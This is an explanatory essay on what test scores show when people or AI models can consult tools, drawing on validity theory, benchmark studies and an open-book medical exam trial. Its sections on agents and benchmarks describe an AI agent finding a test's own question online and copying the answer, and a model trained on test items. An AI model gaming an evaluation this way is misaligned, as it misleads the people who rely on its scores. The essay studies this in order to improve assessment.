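# Testing for understanding when people and AI models can look things up

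## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

Medical schools test students in much the same way that AI developers test models. They compare the answers with a key and count the matches, and people treat the resulting score as a sign of ability. However, a correct answer earns the same mark whether it came from memory, a web page, somebody else or the examinee's own reasoning. There has always been some doubt about what scores show, since students were memorising past papers long before anyone had a computer. Tools have increased that doubt, because a student can now ask a chatbot an exam question and an AI model can search the web during a test.

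### One question, four examinees

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) includes a sample multiple-choice question from its test material in twelve languages. A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had burning on urination for a day, and it is getting worse despite her drinking more water and taking cranberry extract. Her temperature is 36.5°C, her pulse and blood pressure are normal, and she has no tenderness over the kidneys. Which treatment is best: ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline or nitrofurantoin? The answer in the key is nitrofurantoin.

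Suppose four examinees, Ruth, Omar, Ines and Paul, all get this right.

Ruth met the question in a practice paper last month and remembers the answer printed under it.

Omar pastes the question into a search engine. He may well find it, because *Eir* (2024), a paper on Thai medical language models, contains the whole question with a worked solution. He can then copy the answer without thinking about the patient. Or he might find *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (2023), where the same question appears beside a reference passage. The passage lists cephalexin and nitrofurantoin as the typical drugs in pregnancy. Cephalexin isn't among the options, so he can choose nitrofurantoin.

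Ines messages a cousin who is a doctor and copies the reply.

Paul looks at the patient. Burning on urination suggests a urinary infection. Her temperature is normal and her kidneys don't hurt, so the infection has probably stayed in the bladder, and an oral drug should be enough. That counts against ceftriaxone, which is injected. Doctors avoid doxycycline in pregnancy because drugs of its class can affect the baby's teeth and bones, and many of the bacteria responsible for these infections now resist ampicillin. That leaves nitrofurantoin, which she can take at 22 weeks because she is still far enough from delivery.

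The marker gives each of them one point.

A second patient is the same age, at the same stage of pregnancy and has the same burning, but she also has a temperature of 39°C and winces when the doctor taps over her right kidney. The infection has probably reached the kidney. In the Merck Manual entry *Urinary Tract Infection in Pregnancy*, Muñoz advises admitting such patients to hospital and starting intravenous antibiotics, such as ceftriaxone. Nitrofurantoin would be a bad mistake here. Werth explains in *Nitrofurantoin* that the drug reaches a useful concentration in urine but a very low one in blood and tissue, so it can clear an infection from the bladder but not from the kidney.

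Ruth will probably answer nitrofurantoin again because the new question looks almost the same as the old one. Omar probably will too if his search leads him back to the old page. If he finds a good reference on kidney infections instead, he may get it right, but he still has to notice that the fever matters. If Ines can reach her cousin by phone, her answer will be as good as her cousin's. Paul changes his answer, and he reaches the new one the same way he reached the first.

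Muñoz gives cephalexin as the usual first choice for a bladder infection in pregnancy, so the answer key is right in the sense that nitrofurantoin is the best of the four drugs listed. An examinee who knew the subject well might object to the question and still answer it correctly. Muñoz also rules out nitrofurantoin at term, because it can destroy the newborn's red blood cells. If the original patient were 39 weeks pregnant, Paul should reject the drug for her too and ask for an option that isn't on the list.

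How an examinee reached an answer matters a great deal because examiners usually use the score to predict what the examinee will do with the next patient. Testing specialists call the support for such an interpretation of a score its validity. The method would be irrelevant if only the answer to one question were at stake, since the patient wants the right drug and a doctor who checks a reference before prescribing is doing the job properly.

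### Retrieval, reasoning and understanding

Ruth and Omar both relied on retrieval. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots), Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish retrieval from reasoning by how much the information has to change. Retrieval means finding or recalling a fact with little or no transformation, whether from memory, as Ruth did, or from an outside source, as Omar did. Reasoning means deriving something by combining or transforming information through intermediate steps, such as a calculation or a comparison.

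Wang and colleagues treat these as two ends of a continuum, because most tasks need both. For example, Paul reasoned, but only with facts he had already retrieved about what flank pain suggests and which drugs are unsafe in pregnancy. Without those facts, he could not have reasoned his way to an answer. Omar had the reference passage open, but he still did a little reasoning when he crossed off the drug that wasn't an option.

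Some questions depend so heavily on retrieval that reasoning does not help. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a question from a well-known AI test that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which someone who has never met the term cannot derive from the question.

They also separate two ways of answering correctly without reasoning. They define memorization as near-exact recall of a piece of text, which tends to fail once the wording changes by more than a little. They use "comprehension" to mean a learned association that survives rewording, which is less than most people mean by the term. For example, a model asked where Sammy should go to be where the people are can pick "populated areas" simply because the phrases belong together. If Ruth has memorized the text of a question,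 rewording it may be enough to reveal that. If she has learned to associate pregnancy and burning with nitrofurantoin, she will answer a reworded version correctly and still give the wrong drug to the woman with the fever. Rewording a question is therefore a weaker check than changing the facts in it.

Nwadike and colleagues treat reasoning as a kind of search. Each state comes from applying some operation to the previous state, $s_t = f_t(s_{t-1})$, and the search stops at the first step $k$ where a condition $H(x, s_k) = 1$ holds, where $x$ is the question. A fixed recipe can also have many steps, but in a search both the next step and the stopping point depend on the results so far. Paul first asked whether the infection was in the bladder or the kidney, and the answer decided which drugs he considered next.

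This account fits Paul better than it fits an experienced obstetrician, who would recognise the case at a glance, without visible steps. Nwadike and colleagues allow for something like this when they imagine a model that has seen 10,000 similar maths problems and answers the next one by a sort of muscle memory. Yet it would be odd to say that the obstetrician doesn't understand urinary infections. Reasoning on the spot is different from understanding, so a test of one can miss the other.

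The education researcher David Perkins judges understanding by whether a person can "think and act flexibly" with their knowledge in an unfamiliar situation. Project Zero, a research centre at Harvard, quotes him in a booklet on the subject. Neither facts nor routine skill is enough by itself. The book *Teaching for Understanding* describes a student who solves physics problems deftly but may understand very little physics. For testing, a workable definition of understanding is the ability to explain something, apply it to new cases, and say what would change if the facts were different. The obstetrician easily meets this definition, because she would change the prescription as soon as someone mentioned the fever.

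Knowing what would change if a detail of a case were different includes knowing what would stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* gives two examples in which a language model alters one detail of a case and then answers again.

 

In one case from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model changed its starting dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, when the patient's weight went from 50 kg to 100 kg. In the other, the model gave the same cause for an illness when the patient, aged 24, was changed from a man to a woman. An examiner would have had reason to worry about an examinee who changed both answers or neither.

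### How a model uses tools

In a test, a tool is anything the examinee may use beyond its own memory and reasoning, such as a search engine, a calculator, a program that runs code, or another AI model. People can use tools directly, but a language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to use them.

AI models usually look things up in a loop, and a system that works this way is called an agent. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, compare the loop to cooking. A cook thinks "now that everything is cut, I should heat the water", does it, finds there is no salt, and thinks again. Their model alternated between written thoughts and actions in the same way. It could only search for a Wikipedia page and get back the first five sentences, look up the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. A thought adds to the text that the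 model works from at the next step but has no effect on the outside world.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same thing in a commercial product, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model either replies to the user or requests a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a closing message instead of requesting another tool.

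Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write the history of such a run as

$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tau$ a piece of reasoning, $a$ an action and $o$ an observation, meaning whatever comes back from the action. The last step has no observation because the last action is the answer itself.

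If an agent like this is given the original exam question, it could behave like Paul with a textbook. It would reason that the infection is probably in the bladder, search for antibiotics that are safe at 22 weeks, read a passage on nitrofurantoin, and answer. It could also search for the text of the question, open a page with the solution, and answer. Both runs consist of reasoning, action and observation, and both produce the same one-word answer. An evaluator who has a log of the run can tell them apart by checking which pages the agent opened. The log is less helpful if the model remembered the answer from training, because it may then write out plausible steps towards a conclusion it already had.

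### Benchmarks, books and leaks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that lets developers compare AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has 2,500 questions by experts in more than a hundred fields. Examinees can take a benchmark, like any exam, closed-book (without access to outside sources) or open-book (with access). For a model, the outside source is usually the web. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) make the test closed-book by giving the agent an empty list of permitted websites.

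Two kinds of leak can spoil the result. The first is training contamination, which means that developers trained the model on data that included the test's questions or answers. The model is then in Ruth's position, and the test may be measuring its memory rather than its reasoning.

Han and colleagues call it search-time contamination when a model's search during a test brings up the test's own questions or answers. Like Omar with the worked solution on his screen, the model can then copy what the examiner wanted it to work out.

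A closed-book exam prevents search-time contamination but not training contamination, because the model still has what it learned in training. A successful search is not always contamination, either. If the rules allow searching, an examinee who reads about antibiotics in pregnancy and applies the information to the patient has done what an open-book exam is meant to test.

### Answers from someone else

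Ines's case is a different and older problem. Universities call it contract cheating, a term from Clarke and Lancaster (2006), *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism*. They studied RentACoder, a website where customers posted programming jobs and freelancers bid for them. Many of the jobs were legitimate, but some were coursework. They defined contract cheating as students submitting, for academic credit, work they had paid contractors to write.

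Later definitions are less strict about payment. The International Journal for Educational Integrity's introduction to a collection of articles on the subject includes students who "use" a third party for their assessed work, which would cover help from Ines's cousin. This broad sense is the useful one here. It means having someone else produce assessed work and submitting it as one's own, and the "someone else" can be an AI model.

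An examiner can sometimes find the text a plagiarist copied, but work written to order is harder to catch because it may be entirely original. It may also be excellent, so the doubt is about whose ability it shows. If the rules let Ines consult her cousin, her mark is a good measure of the two of them together, and it is misleading only when somebody reads it as a measure of Ines alone.

### The people who check AI systems

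The same doubt applies to supervisors, the people responsible for checking, correcting or approving what an AI system does. Their answer is often just the word "approved", and they have the same tools as everyone else.

Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, while its closing message may be one line reporting that the job is done. The record will show an approval if the programmer supervising the agent reads the code and works out that it does what it should, but also if she reads only the message or passes on a second AI model's verdict that the code looks sound.

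The programmer can reasonably use a second model, which may catch mistakes she would miss. But an organisation would be mistaken to count her signature as an independent human check if she couldn't explain the change or say what would make it unsafe, because the check would then be only as good as the second model.

A system that is usually right makes this harder to see. Suppose an AI system recommends nitrofurantoin for 100 pregnant women with urinary infections, and the recommendation is right for 95 of them but wrong for the other five, whose kidneys are infected. A pharmacist who approves everything without looking will be right 95 times, which would satisfy most examiners. Consulting a second model that also overlooks their fevers will leave the score at 95. A colleague who reads each woman's temperature and asks about flank pain will agree with the system on the same 95 patients, so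 only the other five cases can show the difference between the colleague and the pharmacist.

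## Deciding what the score should mean

The pharmacist who approved every recommendation without looking was right 95 times out of 100. A hospital could reasonably use that figure to predict how many women will get the right drug, provided the AI system and the mix of patients stay the same. It could not use the figure to predict whether the pharmacist will notice a fever. Because a score can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another, examiners need to decide which claim it should support before they write any questions.

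### Measuring too little, or something else as well

Testing specialists call the ability or trait that a test should measure the construct. In the antibiotics example, it might be the ability to choose safe treatment for pregnant women with infections. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to reading a score as a measure of the construct.

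A test has construct underrepresentation when it covers too little of what it is meant to measure. If every patient in an exam has a simple bladder infection, an examinee who always answers nitrofurantoin will get full marks without having to recognise a kidney infection.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when a student who knows the drugs well runs out of time because she reads English slowly. It can also raise them, as when the longest option is usually the right one or a single search turns up a worked solution.

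Whether a tool distorts the score depends on the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure. If the examiner wants to know what Omar can do from memory, using a search engine inflates his mark. If the construct includes finding good guidance, a ban on searching would leave that skill untested. Copying a worked solution would inflate his mark in both cases.

*Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) also treats validity as a matter of degree, which new findings can raise or lower. A score can lose support years after the exam if someone discovers that the questions were already online when people took it.

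### From a performance to a decision

Over two decades from 1992, the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed an approach that breaks the interpretation of a score into a chain of inferences. Suppose an examinee correctly answers 80 out of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

Scoring takes the examiner from the answers to a number. The key has to be correct, and the number has to reflect more than luck. An examinee who knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest can expect to score

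$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so 80% is what an examiner would expect from somebody who knows about 73% of the material.

Generalisation is the step from the score on these 100 questions to the score on all the questions the examiner might have set. If the 100 are a random sample from a large pool, the standard error of an 80% score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, and the score on the whole pool probably lies between 72% and 88%. This calculation fails if the examinee has already seen some of the 100 questions.

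Extrapolation is the inference from performance on exam questions to performance in the work itself. Real patients don't come with four answer options, and they often forget to mention relevant symptoms such as fever. The last inference is the decision about what to do based on the score. A score of 80% might be enough to let a student prescribe under supervision, but it would be alarming in a system that prescribes alone, especially if the 20% it got wrong were the questions about kidney infections.

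Setting the inferences out like this is useful because evidence for one doesn't support the others. With 10,000 questions, the examiner could reduce the standard error to 0.4 percentage points and still know nothing about how the examinee handles a forgetful patient.

### Whether the attribute exists

Messick and Kane both treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The concept of validity* (2004), treat it as a property of the test itself. For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and differences in it change the height of the liquid. Whether a school should close when the reading falls below freezing is a separate question from whether the thermometer is valid.

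This is a stricter standard than prediction. Suppose the best medical students also buy the most practice papers, and the exam reuses questions from those papers. Marks will track ability quite well, even though they come from remembered answers. That might satisfy somebody who only wanted a prediction, but on Borsboom's view the exam isn't measuring prescribing ability at all, and the marks will stop tracking it as soon as the publisher stops printing the papers.

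The other condition is hard to check for something like the "reasoning ability" of a language model. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyses a set of AI benchmark results from July 2026 and reports that the first statistical factor had a share of 74.5%. A single number per model therefore describes the results fairly well, but this figure alone can't show whether one general ability lies behind the scores or developers have been improving many separate abilities at the same time.

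Kane's chain is the more useful guide for an examiner deciding what evidence to collect. Borsboom's causal condition is still worth applying to each score, because a tool, rather than the examinee, can easily be the cause of a right answer.

### One score, three claims

Suppose Paul scores 80% on 100 new prescribing questions. A reader could take this to mean that he can prescribe correctly about 80% of the time without help. To support that claim, the examiner needs good grounds for thinking that he had no help during the exam and had not seen the questions before. For a model, that means a closed-book test with no other tools, and some reason to rule out training contamination. If Paul had a search engine open, his score cannot support the claim, because nobody knows which questions he would have got wrong without it. A closed-book score is also an unsafe guide to how well he would do with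 a search engine, because someone with an excellent memory may be hopeless at searching.

Or the reader could take the score to mean that Paul gets 80% right with a particular drug reference and a particular search engine. The examiner has to record which tools and versions Paul used and how long he had, and check that the answer key didn't appear in his search results. There should also be some reason to expect that he would have the same tools on the job. The claim goes out of date when the tools change. If the search engine starts to show an AI-written answer above its results, Paul's old score may no longer describe what he can do with it. For an AI agent, the examiner also has to record the software that runs its tools.

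Finally, 80% could be the performance of Paul and a chatbot together. The examiner then has to test them as they will work, with the same division of labour and the same person making the final decision. Even then, nobody can credit either of them with the result until each has also taken the test alone. If the chatbot gets 80% alone, Paul may have accepted all its answers, or he may have corrected ten and spoiled ten others. If it gets 90% alone, he lowered the score.

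Messick's threats also apply to trials of AI assistance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial may cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier, or reward the fluent, wordy prose that AI adds. Such a trial can show that scores rose with AI, but not that people became more capable.

The boundary between "Paul with tools" and "Paul and a chatbot" depends on how much the tool can do. If Paul takes a medical exam with a calculator, he still has to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can take the whole exam for him. An examiner who lists the chatbot as just another permitted tool may report the chatbot's ability as Paul's.

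Writing out the full claim that a score is meant to support makes most disputes about whether a tool was allowed easier to settle. The claim might be, "On new questions about antibiotics in pregnancy, with the hospital's drug reference but no chatbot or colleague, this examinee chooses the right drug about 80% of the time."

### Cheating as a validity problem

*Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) argues that universities should treat cheating mainly as a threat to validity, though people usually discuss it as misconduct. The paper begins with how hard cheating is to define. Some scholars include reading a condensed study guide instead of the set text, and a long enough list of offences can lead to the claim that more than 90% of students cheat.

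They then consider why cheating is wrong. A university certifies what its graduates can do, and cheating leaves it without the evidence. This explains the objection better than the idea that cheats learn less, which would also require universities to object to hobbies and part-time jobs. In the paper's terms, submitted work is valid if it represents the student's actual capability.

Giving a student no credit for an outsourced essay is ordinary assessment, not punishment, because the university hasn't yet seen what she can do. An assessment is faulty if it relies on a rule that students will probably break. A take-home essay that is only meaningful when students avoid AI is a poor basis for a high-stakes decision if the university can't stop them using it. Measures against cheating have to meet the same standard. Remote proctoring software may exclude capable students, and a detector of AI-written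 text may give markers false confidence in every student it doesn't flag.

One objection is that cheating is also unfair to other people. Dawson and colleagues cite Bouville's 2009 reply that this objection treats education as a race. If everyone who meets the standard passes, one student's unearned pass takes nothing away from the rest. Dawson and colleagues concede that graduates without the required abilities devalue everybody's degree, though that harm also comes from inaccurate certificates.

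This reply is convincing for a pass/fail exam but not for a scholarship, because the student who came second has lost the money. Unfairness and invalidity can also occur separately. If an entire class sees the exam in advance, the marks are meaningless, although nobody has an advantage over a classmate. If one excellent student looks up a single answer and wins the scholarship by one mark, she has taken the money from someone else, but her score is still a close estimate of her ability. Invalidity therefore explains little of what went wrong with the scholarship.

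So the argument succeeds as an account of how to interpret scores, but universities still need some notion of fairness when they give out prizes or penalties. The paper limits its proposal to systems that compare students with a standard rather than with one another. Public rankings of AI models fall outside that limit because they compare models with one another. Developers use these rankings to compete for customers, so a developer that trains a model on the test questions misleads customers and harms its rivals.

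### Which tools belong to the examinee

Philosophers have argued for decades about what a mind includes, so treating Paul and a chatbot as one examinee may be more than a convenient fiction. They also disagree about whether it matters how a mind produces an answer, and their positions on both questions lead to different exam rules.

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation purely by looking things up. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could pass an hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because any cleverness in its replies was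 the programmers'. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself.

Nobody could build Block's look-up machine, because even if the judge had only 20 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would have to write $20^{30}$ conversations, or about $10^{39}$. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle. But a look-up machine for a fixed exam is practical, and a table with 2,500 rows would get full marks on Humanity's Last Exam.

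This argument applies equally whether the table is in the examinee's head or on a website, so by its standard Ruth, who remembered the printed answer, earns no more credit than Omar, who found it online. An examiner who agrees with Block will therefore care more about what a tool contributes than about where it is, and will credit a finished answer to whoever worked it out.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers were more willing to count tools as part of the mind in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before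 she thought about it. They count the notebook's contents as beliefs because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They add, less confidently, that he must have accepted the information at some point in the past.

On this view, taking Otto's notebook away before an exam would be like interfering with his memory. A student's own well-used notes might count as memory too, and so might a file of notes that an AI agent keeps and relies on from one task to the next. Omar's web page would not, since he had never seen it before. Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would usually meet their conditions. A chatbot that somebody consults all day is a harder case because it is always available and its user may trust it completely, but the user has never considered many of its answers, let alone accepted them.

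Believing something is still far from understanding it. If Otto wrote "bladder infection in pregnancy: nitrofurantoin" in his notebook, he could be in exactly the same position as Ruth.

Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) is more helpful here. For Hills, understanding why something is true means being able to, among other things, follow an explanation, put it in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases with different reasons and conclusions. Someone can know why a thing is true because an expert told them, yet lack these abilities. Ines might correctly report that nitrofurantoin is suitable because the patient is only 22 weeks pregnant, but not know what to do at 39 weeks.

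Hills's account suggests that a test should let tools supply facts and explanations but require the examinee to apply them to a new case. If Ines has to call her cousin again for each new patient, the ability to apply them belongs to the cousin, or perhaps to the pair. The account doesn't settle whether a pair can understand something that neither member does.

Block's machine is a problem for anyone who defines understanding by performance alone. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes ability-based accounts on which a machine can understand if it behaves satisfactorily and succeeds on benchmarks. A big enough lookup table would satisfy that definition. Defenders can correctly answer that no such table will ever exist for open-ended questions, but one could exist for a benchmark, because benchmarks are not open-ended.

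An examiner who names the tools when stating what a score means usually doesn't have to decide whether they are part of the examinee's mind. "Otto with his notebook" clearly describes who was tested either way.

### When models take exams written for people

Examiners can test people's understanding with a few dozen questions because people tend to misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models may not misunderstand things in the same predictable ways.

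They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$, which sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid uses of the concept. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A good exam is made of keystones, which are minimal sets of questions $S$ such that any interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ agrees with it everywhere.

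Let $\mathcal{F}_l$ be the set of interpretations that language models might have. Keystones also work for models if $\mathcal{F}_l$ lies inside $\mathcal{F}_h$, the corresponding set for people. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people can't, a model may answer every keystone correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

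In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a verse with "soft" where the word had to rhyme with "out". When asked, it seemed to recognise that the two don't rhyme.

To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, write examples to order, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models got about 28% of the judgements wrong, and 40% of both the written examples and the edits. The published rate for judgements is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. The conference proceedings give the overall figure as 0.44, but the seven models listed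 there also average 0.55.

The models were also inconsistent. When they judged their own examples and non-examples of a concept, their verdict contradicted their earlier answer about 11% of the time.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the experiment had no human comparison group, and that students often memorise definitions they can't use. The lack of a comparison group is a serious problem, since the authors say that no human would give such a combination of answers. The post also objects to the doubling, with some justice, but then halves all three rates when only the rate for judgements had been doubled. Its figure of 20% for writing and editing is therefore too low.

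There is evidence that people do this too. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite earlier work in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for odd. In their own experiment, 142 people answered simple questions about everyday situations and got 71% right. Most did well when soup was on a stove that somebody turned on, but many failed when the soup was on a table and they had to say whether it would get warmer or colder. A second group tended to repeat its mistakes when asked again, so carelessness doesn't fully explain them.

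The same study compared people with 46 models and found broadly similar errors, which gives some support to using human exams on models. However, two of the strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), matched the human pattern less well, so the resemblance may be weakest in the models that people most want to test.

In the potemkin experiment, a correct definition was weak evidence that the models tested could use a concept, and requiring a few correct judgements as well made the evidence only modestly stronger. The experiment does not establish that models fail in ways that no person would. Examiners should test the use of a concept directly, in people as well as models.

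These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The delay is typical of the field. *Frontier Lag* (2026) finds that the median paper evaluates a model almost one generation behind the best available at the time.

The closest test on newer models is by Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words, such as cutting "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and three other models were all better at spotting the false definitions than at accepting the true ones. Most searched for faults or even invented them, although Opus 4.6 tended to be too lenient. On a test of only false definitions,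 this habit would have looked like knowledge, since an examinee who rejects everything would get full marks. But the models only had to judge definitions, so the study can't show whether they could apply them.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the original question. It compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use that to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark the gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points, with a Llama model falling from 99.4% on recognition to 27.5% on application. On another the gap was at most 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at recognition. The gap between stating knowledge and using it still exists, but its size depends heavily on the model and the test.

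### How benchmark developers justify their scores

Many benchmarks use questions from exams for people. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources. Their 29 expert reviewers examined how well the developers had connected the score to what it was supposed to measure.

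Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested or vague. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in Kane's terms, most developers did not support the step from performance on these questions to performance on similar ones. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

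Bean and colleagues recommend that developers first define what a test is meant to measure and what does not count, such as repeating a memorised answer in a test of reasoning. They also recommend measuring any other skill the questions require. For example, if a reasoning benchmark depends on knowledge of the world, the developer should test that knowledge separately and adjust the score for it.

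Exams written for people can have unintended gaps when they are used to test models. AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Its problems suit the students they were written for, but a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it will do with large numbers.

The review examines GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems whose developers presented it as a way to study informal reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so the developers gave their own model a calculator. Others who use the benchmark may not, and their scores would then differ because of arithmetic rather than reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest letting a model answer with an expression, such as $3 \times 14 + 6$, and having the scoring software work it out. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of primary-school maths, but note that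 models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of training contamination. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of general logical reasoning.

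## Deciding which tools to allow

A calculator takes the arithmetic out of a GSM8K problem and leaves the reasoning. A drug reference might similarly spare doctors the memorising in an exam on prescribing, but it might also ruin the exam if doctors who know very little can look up the answers. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in the United States, had reason to find out. Physicians had asked it for an open-book version of the exam they take to stay certified, because they look things up all the time at work.

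### A trial of an open-book medical exam

Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 physicians to take the same exam either closed-book or open-book, and with either the usual time or extra time. The open-book groups could use UpToDate, an online reference work with articles on diseases and treatments. Looking things up takes time, so the researchers needed a closed-book group with extra time to separate the effect of UpToDate from the effect of a longer exam.

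The exam had 120 questions in two modules of 60, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). Kuehn (2017), reporting for Medscape, gives the time limits as 2 hours and 2 hours 15 minutes. These must be limits for each module, because even the closed-book groups averaged 79.2 seconds per question, more than limits for the whole exam would allow. That gives 120 to 135 seconds per question. The open-book groups averaged 110.3 seconds and used UpToDate for 45% of the questions, so if all the additional time went on those questions, each consultation took a little over a minute.

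The main result concerns discrimination, which is how well a question separates people of high ability from people of low ability. In a common statistical model of exams, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the person's ability, in standard deviations from the average, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is its discrimination. If $a$ is zero, everyone has the same chance. The larger it is, the more ability matters.

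Average discrimination was 0.34 in the closed-book groups and 0.39 in the open-book groups. If these are values of $a$ in the formula above, a physician one standard deviation above average would get a question of medium difficulty right 58% of the time without UpToDate, and a physician one standard deviation below average would get it right 42% of the time. This gap of 17 percentage points would grow to 19 with UpToDate. Contrary to what many people would have expected, UpToDate made the questions slightly better at separating strong physicians from weak ones.

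In this model, the information that a question gives about ability grows with $a^2$, so an open-book question gave about 1.3 times as much information as a closed-book one. But it also took about 1.4 times as long. By this rough calculation, an hour of open-book testing was no more informative than an hour of closed-book testing, so a board that wants to allow UpToDate needs another reason, such as making the exam more like the job.

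Kuehn reports that the more skilled physicians gained more from the open book. This makes sense if people need to understand a case before they know what to look up. For the pregnant woman with a fever, Paul would look up kidney infections. Ruth, who thinks she already knows the answer, might look up nothing or check the dose of the wrong drug.

### One ability or two

Letting physicians use UpToDate could also have turned the exam into a test of searching. Some physicians would then have done well on the questions that rewarded searching and badly on the rest, and an analysis would have found two factors, or underlying patterns in who got which questions right. Lipner and colleagues found one strong factor, with or without UpToDate, and concluded that the exam measured the same thing either way.

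This is good evidence that the exam didn't become mainly a test of searching, but weaker evidence that search skill had no effect on scores. If physicians who know more medicine are also better at using UpToDate, a single factor could reflect both, because the analysis can't separate skills that raise the same people's scores.

The result may also depend on who takes the exam. *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance* compared practising paediatricians with medical students on a paediatrics exam. The paediatricians' open-book and closed-book scores were similar on average and highly correlated. The students scored significantly higher on the open-book exam, and their two sets of scores had a low correlation, so access to the book changed which students scored highest. ABIM's volunteers were much more like the paediatricians. In a survey after the trial, 90% said they used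 UpToDate in their practice.

There are other reasons for caution. The exam didn't count towards certification, so the physicians may not have tried as hard as usual. They could consult only one reference work. ABIM employed three of the four authors, and UpToDate's publisher stood to win the contract for the real exams.

The time limit probably also mattered a great deal. A question that took 79 seconds from memory would have taken nearly 150 with a consultation of average length, and the physicians had at most 135 seconds per question. They couldn't look up everything, so they had to choose, and those who knew more had more time left for the questions they found hard. With unlimited time, a weak physician could have read up on every case, and with much less time, the exam would have favoured fast readers. Only 54% of survey respondents thought they had enough time to look things up, so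 the limit may already have been rather tight.

### What students gained from the internet

Imperial College London switched to open-book exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared the 320 second-year medical students who took the closed-book exam in 2019 with the 337 who took the 2020 exam at home with internet access. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice questions and allowed about a minute per question.

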